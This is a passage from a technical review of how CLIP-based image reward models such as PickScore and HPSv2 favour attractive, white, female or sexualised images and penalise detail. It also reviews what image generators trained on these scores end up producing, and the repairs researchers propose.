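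The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so generator flaws couldn't affect the result. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, both when judging quality (p = 0.0018) and when judging aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

Mannering and colleagues also used the participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard, which shows the size of the effect more clearly. They rated the faces with Elo, a system that converts wins and losses into ratings. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished 124 points ahead, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, or about 52% of comparisons, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that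 test.

The wording of the instruction mattered less. In the first simulation, the generated faces led by 117 points with the quality instruction (equivalent to winning about 66% of comparisons) and by 131 points with the aesthetic one (about 68%).

Mannering and colleagues suggest that the annotators' instructions may explain why ImageReward is less biased. Its annotators ranked images by agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, while Pick-a-Pic's users were told to click the image they personally preferred. That may be part of the explanation, but two percentage points seem too few to account for the difference between correlations of 0.30 and 0.64. ImageReward's annotators also described and rated each image before ranking it, which may have focused them on quality. The model itself started from BLIP, and most of its layers were frozen during training, so it may have learned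 less about appeal.

The experiment has one serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The tests of the scoring models don't have this problem because the labels in CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500 came from other people.

Whether the raters made a mistake depends on what they were asked. Pick-a-Pic's users did nothing wrong by choosing a face they liked. Developers make a mistake when they treat the resulting score as a measure of image quality or agreement with the prompt.

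### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues also used HPSv2.1 to guide image generation with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the random starting noise to raise the image's score, without changing the generator. The generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well at first, producing faces with an average estimated attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps, the average was 0.87, although HPSv2.1 was supposed to reward agreement with the prompt. With SDXL-Turbo, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

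A preference for attractive faces learned in preference training would explain this if it affects the score more than matching the prompt does. CLIP's trouble with captions could also contribute. If the text encoder gives "attractive face" and "unattractive face" similar vectors, making the face attractive would barely lower the score for matching the prompt. Running the same test with ViT-H/14 as the reward would help separate the two explanations, but Mannering and colleagues didn't do this. If optimizing for ViT-H/14's score also made the faces attractive, part of the failure would be inherited from CLIP.

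In a smaller test with 300 images and prompts for unattractive faces, attractive faces and faces of unspecified attractiveness, optimization made the faces more attractive in all three cases. According to a classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces whose apparent age changed looked younger.

Training the generators themselves had similar results. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 for three rounds and a small face generator on PickScore. In both runs, faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In the PickScore run, many non-white faces also changed to white ones.

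### Do the scores penalize detail?

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward score richly detailed images too low because their backbones, CLIP and BLIP, learned to penalize content that the text doesn't mention.

Their argument divides the information in an image $v$ into the part it shares with the prompt $t$ and the rest:

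$$I(v)=I(v;t)+I(v|t)$$

For the prompt "a cat", the first part is whatever shows that the picture contains a cat. The second includes the sofa, the lighting and the pattern of the fur. Ba and colleagues then approximate CLIP's score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t)\approx\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

The information shared by the image and the prompt appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score, but the image's extra information appears only in the denominator. So once an image shows everything in the prompt, adding detail can only lower the score.

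Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information. The table compares the approximate CLIP score with the share of the prompt that the image shows, $I(v;t)/I(t)$.

| Image | Shared | Extra | Approximate CLIP score | Share of prompt shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the prompt | 2 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| The whole prompt, plain | 4 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| The whole prompt, detailed | 4 | 12 | 0.50 | 1 |
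| The whole prompt, extremely detailed | 4 | 60 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last image scores below the one that omits half of the prompt.

A better generator may increase both the image's total information and the information it shares with the prompt. For small changes, the score falls only if the total information grows more than twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the shared information. Ba and colleagues think early generators improved their scores by matching prompts better, while recent ones mostly add detail and so score lower.

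The formula is an assumption that would hold exactly if the encoders listed facts, with a 1 for each fact present and a 0 for each one absent. The dot product of the two lists would then count the shared facts, and each vector's length would be the square root of its number of facts. But CLIP doesn't necessarily give every visible detail its own place in the vector. If the image encoder left out the fur's pattern, adding that pattern to the image wouldn't lower the score.

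CLIP's training objective implies a narrower penalty. If training minimized the loss perfectly, the scaled cosine would equal

$$\log\frac{p(t\mid v)}{p(t)}$$

plus a constant, where $p(t\mid v)$ is the probability that this image comes with this caption. Extra detail then lowers the score only when it makes the caption less likely. A castle behind the cat would do that, because people who post such a picture will probably mention the castle. Finer fur would make little difference, because captions rarely describe it. Real CLIP models fall short of this ideal, so they may penalize more than the objective requires.

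The argument also leaves out preference training. If people usually choose the more detailed of two images, training on their choices should weaken the penalty. Only experiments can show how much of it remains in PickScore.

### Ba and colleagues' experiments

For their main test, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 short prompts from a later version of Pick-a-Pic and had language models add details of style and content. They then used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to make an image from each expanded prompt. Each original prompt now had three images: the one a Pick-a-Pic user rejected, the one the user chose, and the new detailed one. The table shows how often each model ranked the images in the expected order.

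| Model | User's choice above rejected image | Detailed image above user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| BLIP (matching score) | 63.9% | 58.3% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| ICT | 64.7% | 100% |

CLIP barely favored the detailed images, but PickScore favored them in three quarters of cases. This suggests that preference training removed or outweighed much of any penalty for detail. ImageReward did no better than BLIP on these images, which is consistent with ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces.

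The figures in the last column rest on Ba and colleagues' assumption that the detailed image is better than the user's choice. Nobody compared the two, so the figures don't measure accuracy on human choices. Experts checked 1,000 examples and found that 95% of the images met the requirements, but this doesn't show that people would prefer them. The detailed images also came from a newer generator than the other two, so a model could favor them for reasons unrelated to detail.

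A second experiment avoids the problem with the generators. Ba and colleagues gave 800 short prompts and their expanded versions to the same six generators and compared the images' average scores. All the CLIP-based and BLIP-based models they tested scored the images from expanded prompts lower, while the aesthetic predictor scored them higher.

These models use different scales, so the size of the drop needs a common unit. One option is the difference between two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer SDXL, on the short prompts. Averaged over the six generators, the expanded prompts cost each model this share of that difference:

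| Model | Average drop | Gain from SD 1.5 to SDXL | Drop as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.019 | 0.031 | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.114 | 1.164 | 10% |
| HPSv2 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 27% |
| BLIP (matching score) | 0.077 | 0.110 | 70% |
| ImageReward | 0.086 | 0.531 | 16% |

The HPSv2 percentage is rough because its published scores have only three decimals. The unit also favors the preference models, which probably score SDXL higher for its looks. Still, PickScore's cosine fell by only about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for CLIP. The penalty for detail looks like an inherited bias that preference training greatly reduced but did not remove.

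Some of the drop in score may be justified, because an expanded prompt can produce an image that doesn't match the original request. Ba and colleagues filtered their expanded prompts to prevent this, but some images could still have failed to match.

### The ICT score

As a replacement, Ba and colleagues propose the Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score, which is meant to measure how much of the prompt an image shows without subtracting anything for extra content. In theory it is the last column of the worked example, $I(v;t)/I(t)$. To train it, they needed a target value for each image. For the Pick-a-Pic images, they used

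$$\min\!\left(\frac{\text{CLIP}(v,t)}{\theta},\,1\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold above which an image gets full marks. (They also capped the rejected image's target at that of the chosen one.) The detailed images got a target of 1 automatically.

The trained model then ranked the detailed image above the user's choice every time. Since all the detailed images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ICT may partly have learned to recognize that generator. It matched users' actual choices 64.7% of the time, about as often as CLIP and ten percentage points less often than PickScore.

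Ba and colleagues trained a second model, HP, to judge an image's quality without the prompt, and used both models to tune a faster version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the generator tuned on ICT to the original 56.2% of the time, and the one tuned on HP 70.9% of the time. A generator tuned on the product of the two scores beat one tuned on PickScore in 71.4% of comparisons. Both rewards therefore helped, but HP, which doesn't use the prompt, helped more than the corrected matching score.

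Their PickScore results also contradict part of their argument. They warn that existing preference models push strong generators toward sparse, unattractive images, but when they tuned the same generator on PickScore, they observed more detail, along with distorted colors and styles. These images scored 6.92 on the aesthetic predictor, compared with 6.56 for the original generator and 6.78 for the original with expanded prompts.

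### How both biases can exist

A model can lower an image's score for content the prompt doesn't mention and still favor attractive images. Suppose the three numbers in an image vector stand for the requested content, other content and polish, and CLIP's prompt vector is (1, 0, 0). If preference training changes the prompt vector to (1, 0, 1), polish also counts toward the score.

| Image | Vector | Cosine before training | Cosine after training |
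|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Polished, with extra content | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Polished, without extra content | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.87 |

After training, the polished image with extra content scores higher than the plain one, but it would score even higher without the extra content. Ba and colleagues' expanded prompts may have added both polish and extra content, in which case the gain from polish would be partly cancelled by the loss from extra content. Measuring the two effects separately would require one set of images with better lighting and texture but the same objects, and another with more objects but the same lighting and texture.

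This account fits the view of Ban and colleagues that PickScore mainly captures aesthetic appeal. It also fits the results in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025), by Guo, Qian, Hasan and Du, who found that preference models penalize images that faithfully follow prompts for unconventional aesthetics, and score historically important artworks far below AI-generated images. A model that scores the same kind of polish highly under every prompt would produce both results even if its text encoder encoded the request correctly.

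### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited several reward models for racial and gender bias. They included CLIP, so we can ask how much of the bias came from the backbone.

In one experiment, Magid and colleagues started with images of Asian, Black, Latino and white people in various occupations. The prompts named only the occupation, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", so to get an image of, say, a Black doctor, they first searched for random noise that produced one. They then used ReNO to adjust the noise until the image scored higher on the model being tested.

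Optimizing for HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-white people into images that a classifier labeled white. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. The classifier still labeled nearly all the images of white people as white after optimization.

When Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, the images of non-white people were more likely to keep their apparent race. The direction of the optimization therefore mattered, which is some evidence against the possibility that these images were unstable and any change to the noise would bring back the white faces that the generator usually produces.

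ReNO's standard setup uses ViT-H/14 as its CLIP model and HPSv2.1 as its HPS model. If Magid and colleagues kept these, they compared HPSv2.1 with its own backbone, and preference training more than doubled an effect that the backbone already had. The exact increase is uncertain because ReNO weights the scores differently, and its weights don't ensure that each score changes the image equally strongly.

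A second experiment scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even with negative descriptions such as "dishonest". PickScore and CLIP showed smaller differences. PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone, so the difference between their results probably comes from the preference data or other details of training.

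Occupational stereotypes look more like an inherited bias. Magid and colleagues report that reward models in general, including ones not trained on human preferences, tended to score men higher in occupations where most workers are men, and women higher in occupations where most are women. CLIP could have learned this association from web images and their captions. It isn't clear from the audit whether preference training made it stronger.

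The results for gender also suggest that different preference models changed CLIP in different ways. In the audit, optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26% of the female images to male, and optimizing for ImageReward changed more than 39%. Mannering and colleagues found the opposite when they optimized faces for HPSv2.1. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, but their results for CLIP agree, since CLIP also gave masculine faces higher scores in Mannering and colleagues' editing experiment.

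*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) traced social bias from people's choices through the preference models HPSv2, HPSv2.1 and PickScore to video generators. The datasets behind these preference models, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, both showed gender preferences and strongly favored images of white people.

The preference models reproduced and amplified these biases. Cai and colleagues then trained a video generator using preference models that favored men or women, which changed how the generator portrayed gender. These results suggest that the human choices are one source of the bias, though CLIP may have had some of it before preference training.

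*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that the visual features of CLIP-based rewards encode perceived demographics. A model must be able to recognize race and gender before it can learn to favor one group. It may have inherited that ability from CLIP, even if it learned the preference for one group during preference training.

All of these results concern perceived race, not skin tone. According to the supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score*, the researchers tried classifying skin tone but found the estimates too sensitive to lighting and shading. They instead used a CLIP encoder to compare each image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. This classifier may therefore share some of the biases it was used to detect.

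### Sexual content

Magid and colleagues also tested whether raising a score makes images more sexual. They prompted for full-body photographs of men and women in ordinary situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. They then used a classifier to detect sexual or otherwise unsafe content and another tool to measure how much of the visible person was bare skin.

PickScore caused the largest increase on both measures. The share of images classified as unsafe rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The bias seems to be largely acquired rather than inherited from CLIP, since PickScore had a stronger effect than CLIP. PickScore also had a stronger effect than HPS. If the HPS version tested was HPSv2.1, the two models share a backbone and differ mainly in their preference data.

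In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) noticed the same difference that the audit measured, but after training generators instead of adjusting their noise. Generators tuned on PickScore produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than those tuned on HPSv2, even when the prompts didn't ask for them. The researchers used prompts from Pick-a-Pic for both rewards, so the tuning prompts don't explain the difference. They mention the result only briefly in an appendix and give no counts.

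They attribute the difference to how the preference data was collected. Pick-a-Pic contains many sexual prompts, despite efforts to remove users who generated such images. For HPSv2, ChatGPT cleaned up the prompts, which reduced unsafe content.

This explanation is plausible because Pick-a-Pic's users were choosing images for themselves. Someone who asks for a sexual image will often prefer the more explicit of two results, and training on that choice raises the score of explicit images for that prompt. The effect can spread to harmless prompts if training also moves their vectors toward the features of explicit images. Retraining PickScore on Pick-a-Pic without the sexual prompts would show how much of the bias comes from them.

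## What image generators do when trained on these scores

Training a generator on a preference score makes it produce more of whatever raises that score, whether or not people want it. Some of the resulting faults may come from CLIP. But if a fault also appears with rewards that aren't built on CLIP, it is weak evidence that preference models inherit CLIP's weaknesses.

### How a score changes a generator

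If developers use a score only to choose among finished images, an error in the score can change which image they pick, but the generator stays the same. Training on the score changes the generator, so it produces more images whose scores the error inflates.

A common reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the scores of several images made for one prompt. It gives each image an advantage, which *Flow-OPD* (2026) defines as

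$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the image's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose four images get PickScores of 22.0, 22.1, 22.1 and 22.6. Their advantages are −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and 1.71. If the last image scored higher only because of a stray caption, the generator will start adding stray captions. The advantages would be the same if the gaps were ten times smaller, so even a slight error in the score can steer training. (Some versions divide by the spread of scores across many prompts, which reduces this effect.)

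Other methods use gradients. CLIP and its descendants are neural networks, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change the image to raise it. *FuseDream* (2021) did this with plain CLIP and easily found images that looked almost identical to the originals but scored much higher. In another experiment, it started from a picture of a dog and optimized for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog.

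A fixed test can easily miss such errors. Suppose one image in 10,000 has a flaw that inflates its score. A test with 1,000 images would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Each training run described in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated 2,304,000 images, so the flaw would appear about 230 times even if training didn't make it more common.

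A generator can also lose an ability without exploiting any error in the score. If training changes its parameters by $\Delta\theta$, another ability $J_k$ changes by roughly $\nabla J_k\cdot\Delta\theta$, which can be negative. *Flow-OPD* uses this kind of approximation to explain why training on a single reward damages other skills. If a generator gets worse at composition after training on PickScore, the reason may be only that PickScore did not reward keeping that skill.

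### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator on different rewards and tracked what happened to the other scores. The generator was Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it on four rewards:

- HPS, a CLIP-based preference score. The paper cites HPSv2, though example scores as high as 0.336 suggest HPSv2.1.
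- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

PickScore, the aesthetic score and VQAScore served only as measures, so the study doesn't show what training on PickScore does.

Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered the scores from Grounding DINO and ORM. The measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the scores for prompt agreement but lowered HPS and the aesthetic score. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, although it shares a backbone with HPSv2.

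If the generator had raised HPS mainly by exploiting an error in that backbone, PickScore would probably have risen too. The aesthetic score, which also uses CLIP features, did rise, but it was trained on ratings of visual appeal. The pattern therefore fits a preference for appealing images better than an error common to all CLIP models.

Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the trained generators' images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. Higher ratings are better.

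| Reward | 1B: consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | 7B: consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

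HPS improved the small generator on all three ratings. It improved the larger generator's aesthetics but reduced its realism and, slightly, its consistency. Grounding DINO also reduced the larger generator's realism, but by less.

Combining the two rewards raised all three ratings for both generators. But the images still had unnaturally strong colors and malformed bodies and objects. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a question-answering model, did no better overall with the 7B generator than HPS and Grounding DINO alone.

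The strong colors appeared only when HPS was part of the reward, so they are more likely than the loss of realism to be inherited from CLIP. But plain CLIP doesn't seem to reward the same things as HPS. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's score alone, and over 400 steps that score rose by 7.3% while HPS fell by 2.8%. Preference training is a more likely source of the colors, since Pick-a-Pic's users also tended to choose images made at high guidance scales, which are often more vivid.

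### Malformed bodies and objects

All four training runs by Hong and colleagues produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scores could detect these artifacts, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained artifacts. A score was correct if it was higher for the clean image, and ties counted as half correct.

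| Score | Built on | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | vision-language model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | vision-language model | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | Qwen2.5-VL | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

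With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS did no better than guessing. Grounding DINO and ORM had similar overall accuracy because they gave most pairs identical scores. When their scores differed, they were right about three quarters of the time. During training, a tie doesn't push the generator toward or away from artifacts. HPS always scores the two images differently, but which one it scores higher has almost nothing to do with the artifacts.

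The two CLIP-based scores had the lowest accuracy in this table, but this is limited evidence of a weakness in CLIP because the test didn't include an unmodified CLIP or PickScore. ImageReward's advantage could come from its BLIP backbone or from its annotators, who had to check each image for problems such as distorted bodies. Artifacts in a generator trained on HPS are also poor evidence that HPS inherited a weakness from CLIP, because training on Grounding DINO, which is not built on CLIP, produced artifacts too.

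Some of the other scores are less independent of CLIP than they seem. The main version of VQAScore, like the aesthetic score, contains a CLIP image encoder. ORM and UnifiedReward are vision-language models, many of which use image encoders trained much as CLIP was. Grounding DINO is therefore the study's most independent comparison.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own addition. They didn't retrain Qwen2.5-VL but searched for a better question to ask it, using about 200 labeled images. The original question was whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. The final version also lists things to check, such as lighting and object placement, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is

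$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the model's probabilities of answering yes or no when asked whether there are artifacts. Adding this score to HPS and Grounding DINO raised the 7B generator's realism on WISE from 0.57 to 0.65, while aesthetics fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Consistency hardly changed. On another benchmark, which rates how plausible images look, the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports an increase from 0.85 to 1.07 when ArtifactReward was added to HPS alone.

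Training on HPSv2 doesn't always make artifacts worse. *DiT-Air* (2025) used gradients from HPSv2 to improve a generator on the 2,000 prompts where the generator scored lowest. HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images, so the developers stopped training early. The paper reports fewer structural artifacts and better agreement with the prompt after training. Moderate training on a flawed score can still help, especially when the generator starts out making obvious mistakes.

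### Composition and requested text

Li and colleagues trained nine versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and their results show what happens to PickScore and HPSv2.1 when a generator gets better at composition or writing. Their new reward uses prompts such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares", and a program checks the pixels of the resulting images without a neural network.

The table leaves out four versions that mix these rewards. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colors and positions. GenEval2, a later version, uses a vision-language model as the judge. Text accuracy measures how correctly the generator writes the words the prompt asks for.

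| Training reward | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.841 | 0.300 |
| Colored shapes, easy prompts | 0.729 | 0.587 | 0.849 | 0.294 |
| Colored shapes, full range | 0.709 | 0.536 | 0.847 | 0.291 |
| GenEval2 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.297 |
| Text recognition | 0.625 | 0.962 | 0.844 | 0.290 |
| Five rewards, including PickScore | 0.739 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.294 |

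No version of the generator was trained on a preference score alone. The version trained on five rewards improved at composition and text rendering, but its rewards included direct tests of both, so the improvement can't be attributed to PickScore.

Training on text recognition doubled text accuracy, yet PickScore hardly moved and HPSv2.1 fell. Li and colleagues computed these average scores on general prompts from Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, most of which probably don't ask for any words, so the two scores may still be able to recognize correct writing. But a developer who watched only these averages could miss a large improvement in text accuracy.

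HPSv2.1 may also have failed to reflect an improvement in general quality. On 160 prompts without synthetic shapes, people preferred the version trained on easy shape prompts to the original in 71.6% of comparisons. Its HPSv2.1 score was lower than the original's, but its PickScore and HPSv3 scores were higher. Again, the scores and the human comparisons used different prompts. Li and colleagues also noticed that this version sometimes drew objects without shading, which could explain the lower HPSv2.1 score.

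*DiffusionNFT* (2025) has the best figures on the effect of training on PickScore itself. Its comparison table includes a released version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that was presumably trained with PickScore as the reward, since its PickScore rose far more than that of the two other released versions.

| Measure | Before | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.34 | 23.50 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.279 | 0.316 |
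| ImageReward | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.280 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Composition became worse. HPSv2.1 rose along with PickScore, which could reflect a CLIP error they share. But ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, also rose, and plain CLIP's score fell slightly. The training seems to have exploited traits common to preference models more than traits common to CLIP models.

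Text accuracy rose by 0.09, but this doesn't necessarily mean that PickScore gives credit for the prompt's words in an image. In Li and colleagues' study, training only on colored shapes raised text accuracy by 0.11, so a generator can apparently get better at writing even when its reward doesn't involve letters.

CLIP's weakness at composition could help explain the loss on GenEval, since a score that barely responds to wrong arrangements can't prevent them. But preference models without a CLIP backbone have a similar problem. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on either PickScore or their own Qwen-based reward alone, both versions lost to the original more often than they won on prompt faithfulness, and they got worse as training continued. Overall results were even worse with another generator, Ideogram-4. Gemini preferred the version trained on PickScore to the original 33.4%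 of the time, and the version trained on the Qwen-based reward only 26.6%.

Ban and colleagues blame the use of a single overall score, in which attractiveness can make up for a missing object. HPSv3, which also has a Qwen backbone, is an example. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) adjusted only the settings that control how a generator produces an image. For most settings, optimizing for HPSv3 improved that score, but Gemini's judgments became less favorable. For one prompt that specified a black-and-white film look, HPSv3 scored a color image higher than a black-and-white one.

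Combining rewards helps less when they come from similar models. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore are commonly used together, but all three are CLIP models, since HPSv2.1 still uses ViT-H/14, according to *DualHeads* (2026). Ban and colleagues tested this kind of combination on FLUX.2-dev, with additional training stages for composition and text. With Gemini as the judge, the trained generator beat the original in only 29.0% of comparisons. Shared CLIP errors may have contributed, but training on a checklist judged by a Qwen model did only slightly better, at 36.6%.

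### Human judgments of images trained on PickScore

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge the results of two ways of training an image generator on PickScore. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other kept correcting the reward during training. Whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than a set of good reference images, the second method retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the reference images higher.

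Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 3, whose average PickScore was 21.70. Ordinary training raised the average to 22.82 and the corrected method raised it to 22.78, so the two results were almost equal. But 12 expert evaluators preferred the image quality of the corrected method in 70% of comparisons.

Even with the correction, image quality, which included freedom from distortions, was worse than the original Stable Diffusion 3's, although evaluators preferred the new images for aesthetics 72.6% of the time. Similarly, training on text recognition improved agreement with the prompt but made the images less attractive. That reward isn't a CLIP preference model, so this kind of trade-off isn't specific to models built on CLIP.

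Mao and colleagues also replaced PickScore with a reward based on DINOv2, an image network trained without captions. The resulting generator improved on Stable Diffusion 3 in aesthetics, quality and agreement with the prompt. It won 93.5% of quality comparisons against the generator trained on PickScore in the ordinary way.

A reward built on DINOv2 can't inherit CLIP's problems with written words and captions, because DINOv2 never learned to match images with text. But this reward also learned from reference images made by Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. When the researchers used DINOv2 only to measure similarity to those images, without continually retraining the reward, evaluators liked the results much less. Replacing CLIP therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement.

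### Why Ban and colleagues added a separate penalty

Ban and colleagues cancel an image's positive preference reward when a vision-language model finds garbled text in it. They chose this penalty after examining 205 failures of their best generator from the first stage of training. The generator repeatedly added garbled or unrequested text, for example on a napkin, and made images photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style, such as that of the illustrator Elsa Beskow.

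Judging by the reported win rates, the best generator at that stage was trained on the Qwen-based reward, not PickScore. It won 64.2% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, while the PickScore version won 58.1%. If they examined the Qwen-trained generator, the garbled text came from training with a reward that isn't built on CLIP, so it isn't evidence that PickScore inherited CLIP's response to written words.

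The penalty works on the preference reward $z$ after rescaling:

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the vision-language model finds one of the two problems and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a reward of 1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays the same. A clean image gets no bonus. Ban and colleagues also tried adding a reward for clean images, but the generator trained this way with PickScore won only 41.9% of comparisons, compared with 57.1% for the penalty. They argue that a bonus would give the generator another score to exploit.

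The penalty didn't raise the overall win rate in either case. With the Qwen-based reward, the share of wins due to clean text rose from 3% to 9%, but the generator lost some of its advantage in composition and style. Averaging the weights of the versions with and without the penalty gave the highest win rates, 66.0% with the Qwen-based reward and 62.6% with PickScore.

### Images with the prompt written in them

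The clearest sign that these scores inherited CLIP's sensitivity to text in images would be a generator that learned to write the prompt in its images. Searches of arXiv found no report of this from training on PickScore or HPSv2.

Plain CLIP does lead image generators to write the prompt's words in the image. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) used VQGAN+CLIP, a method that adjusts an image to raise CLIP's score for the prompt. The images for "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained those words. *TikZero* (2025) found a related problem in CLIPScore when comparing programs that draw scientific figures from captions. One program scored higher than the others, apparently because it copied more of the caption into the figure. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

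The lack of similar reports for PickScore and HPSv2 makes a very strong effect less likely. Recent generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 can spell short words. If writing the prompt in the image easily produced a much higher PickScore, generators trained for thousands of steps would probably have learned to do it, and researchers who inspected the images would probably have noticed. Black and colleagues noticed the equivalent trick when they used LLaVA to judge animal counts.

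A weaker effect could easily have gone unnoticed. VQGAN+CLIP can change almost any part of an image to raise the score, while a trained generator has to build on what it can already draw. Older generators could hardly spell, and many prompts are too long to write out. Drawing the requested object may also raise the score more than writing its name, or preference training may have lowered scores for lettering in general, offsetting the gain from the right word. Some developers penalize a generator for moving away from its original version, which makes unusual solutions less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) found that this penalty considerably reduced reward hacking, though some prompts still caused it.

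Tests of text accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either, because their prompts ask for text. A better check would use prompts that don't ask for text and count how often the prompt's words appear in a generator's images before and after training on PickScore. The version that *DiffusionNFT* evaluated would be a convenient place to start. The same generator could also be trained on scores from the unmodified ViT-H/14. If that version wrote the prompt's words and the PickScore version didn't, preference training would have made the weakness harder to exploit.

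## Repairs, and what they show about the cause

Attempts to repair these scores can also help identify what causes their weaknesses. If changing one part of a model removes a weakness, the weakness depended on that part. This reasoning has limits, because a strong new part can make up for a fault that remains elsewhere, and most repairs change several parts at once.

### Replacing the backbone

HPSv3 drops CLIP altogether. Ma and colleagues feed the prompt and the image together into Qwen2-VL-7B, and a small added network turns the result into a score. For each image, this network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single number. The predicted probability that people prefer the first of two images averages over both distributions:

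$$P=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}}\right]$$

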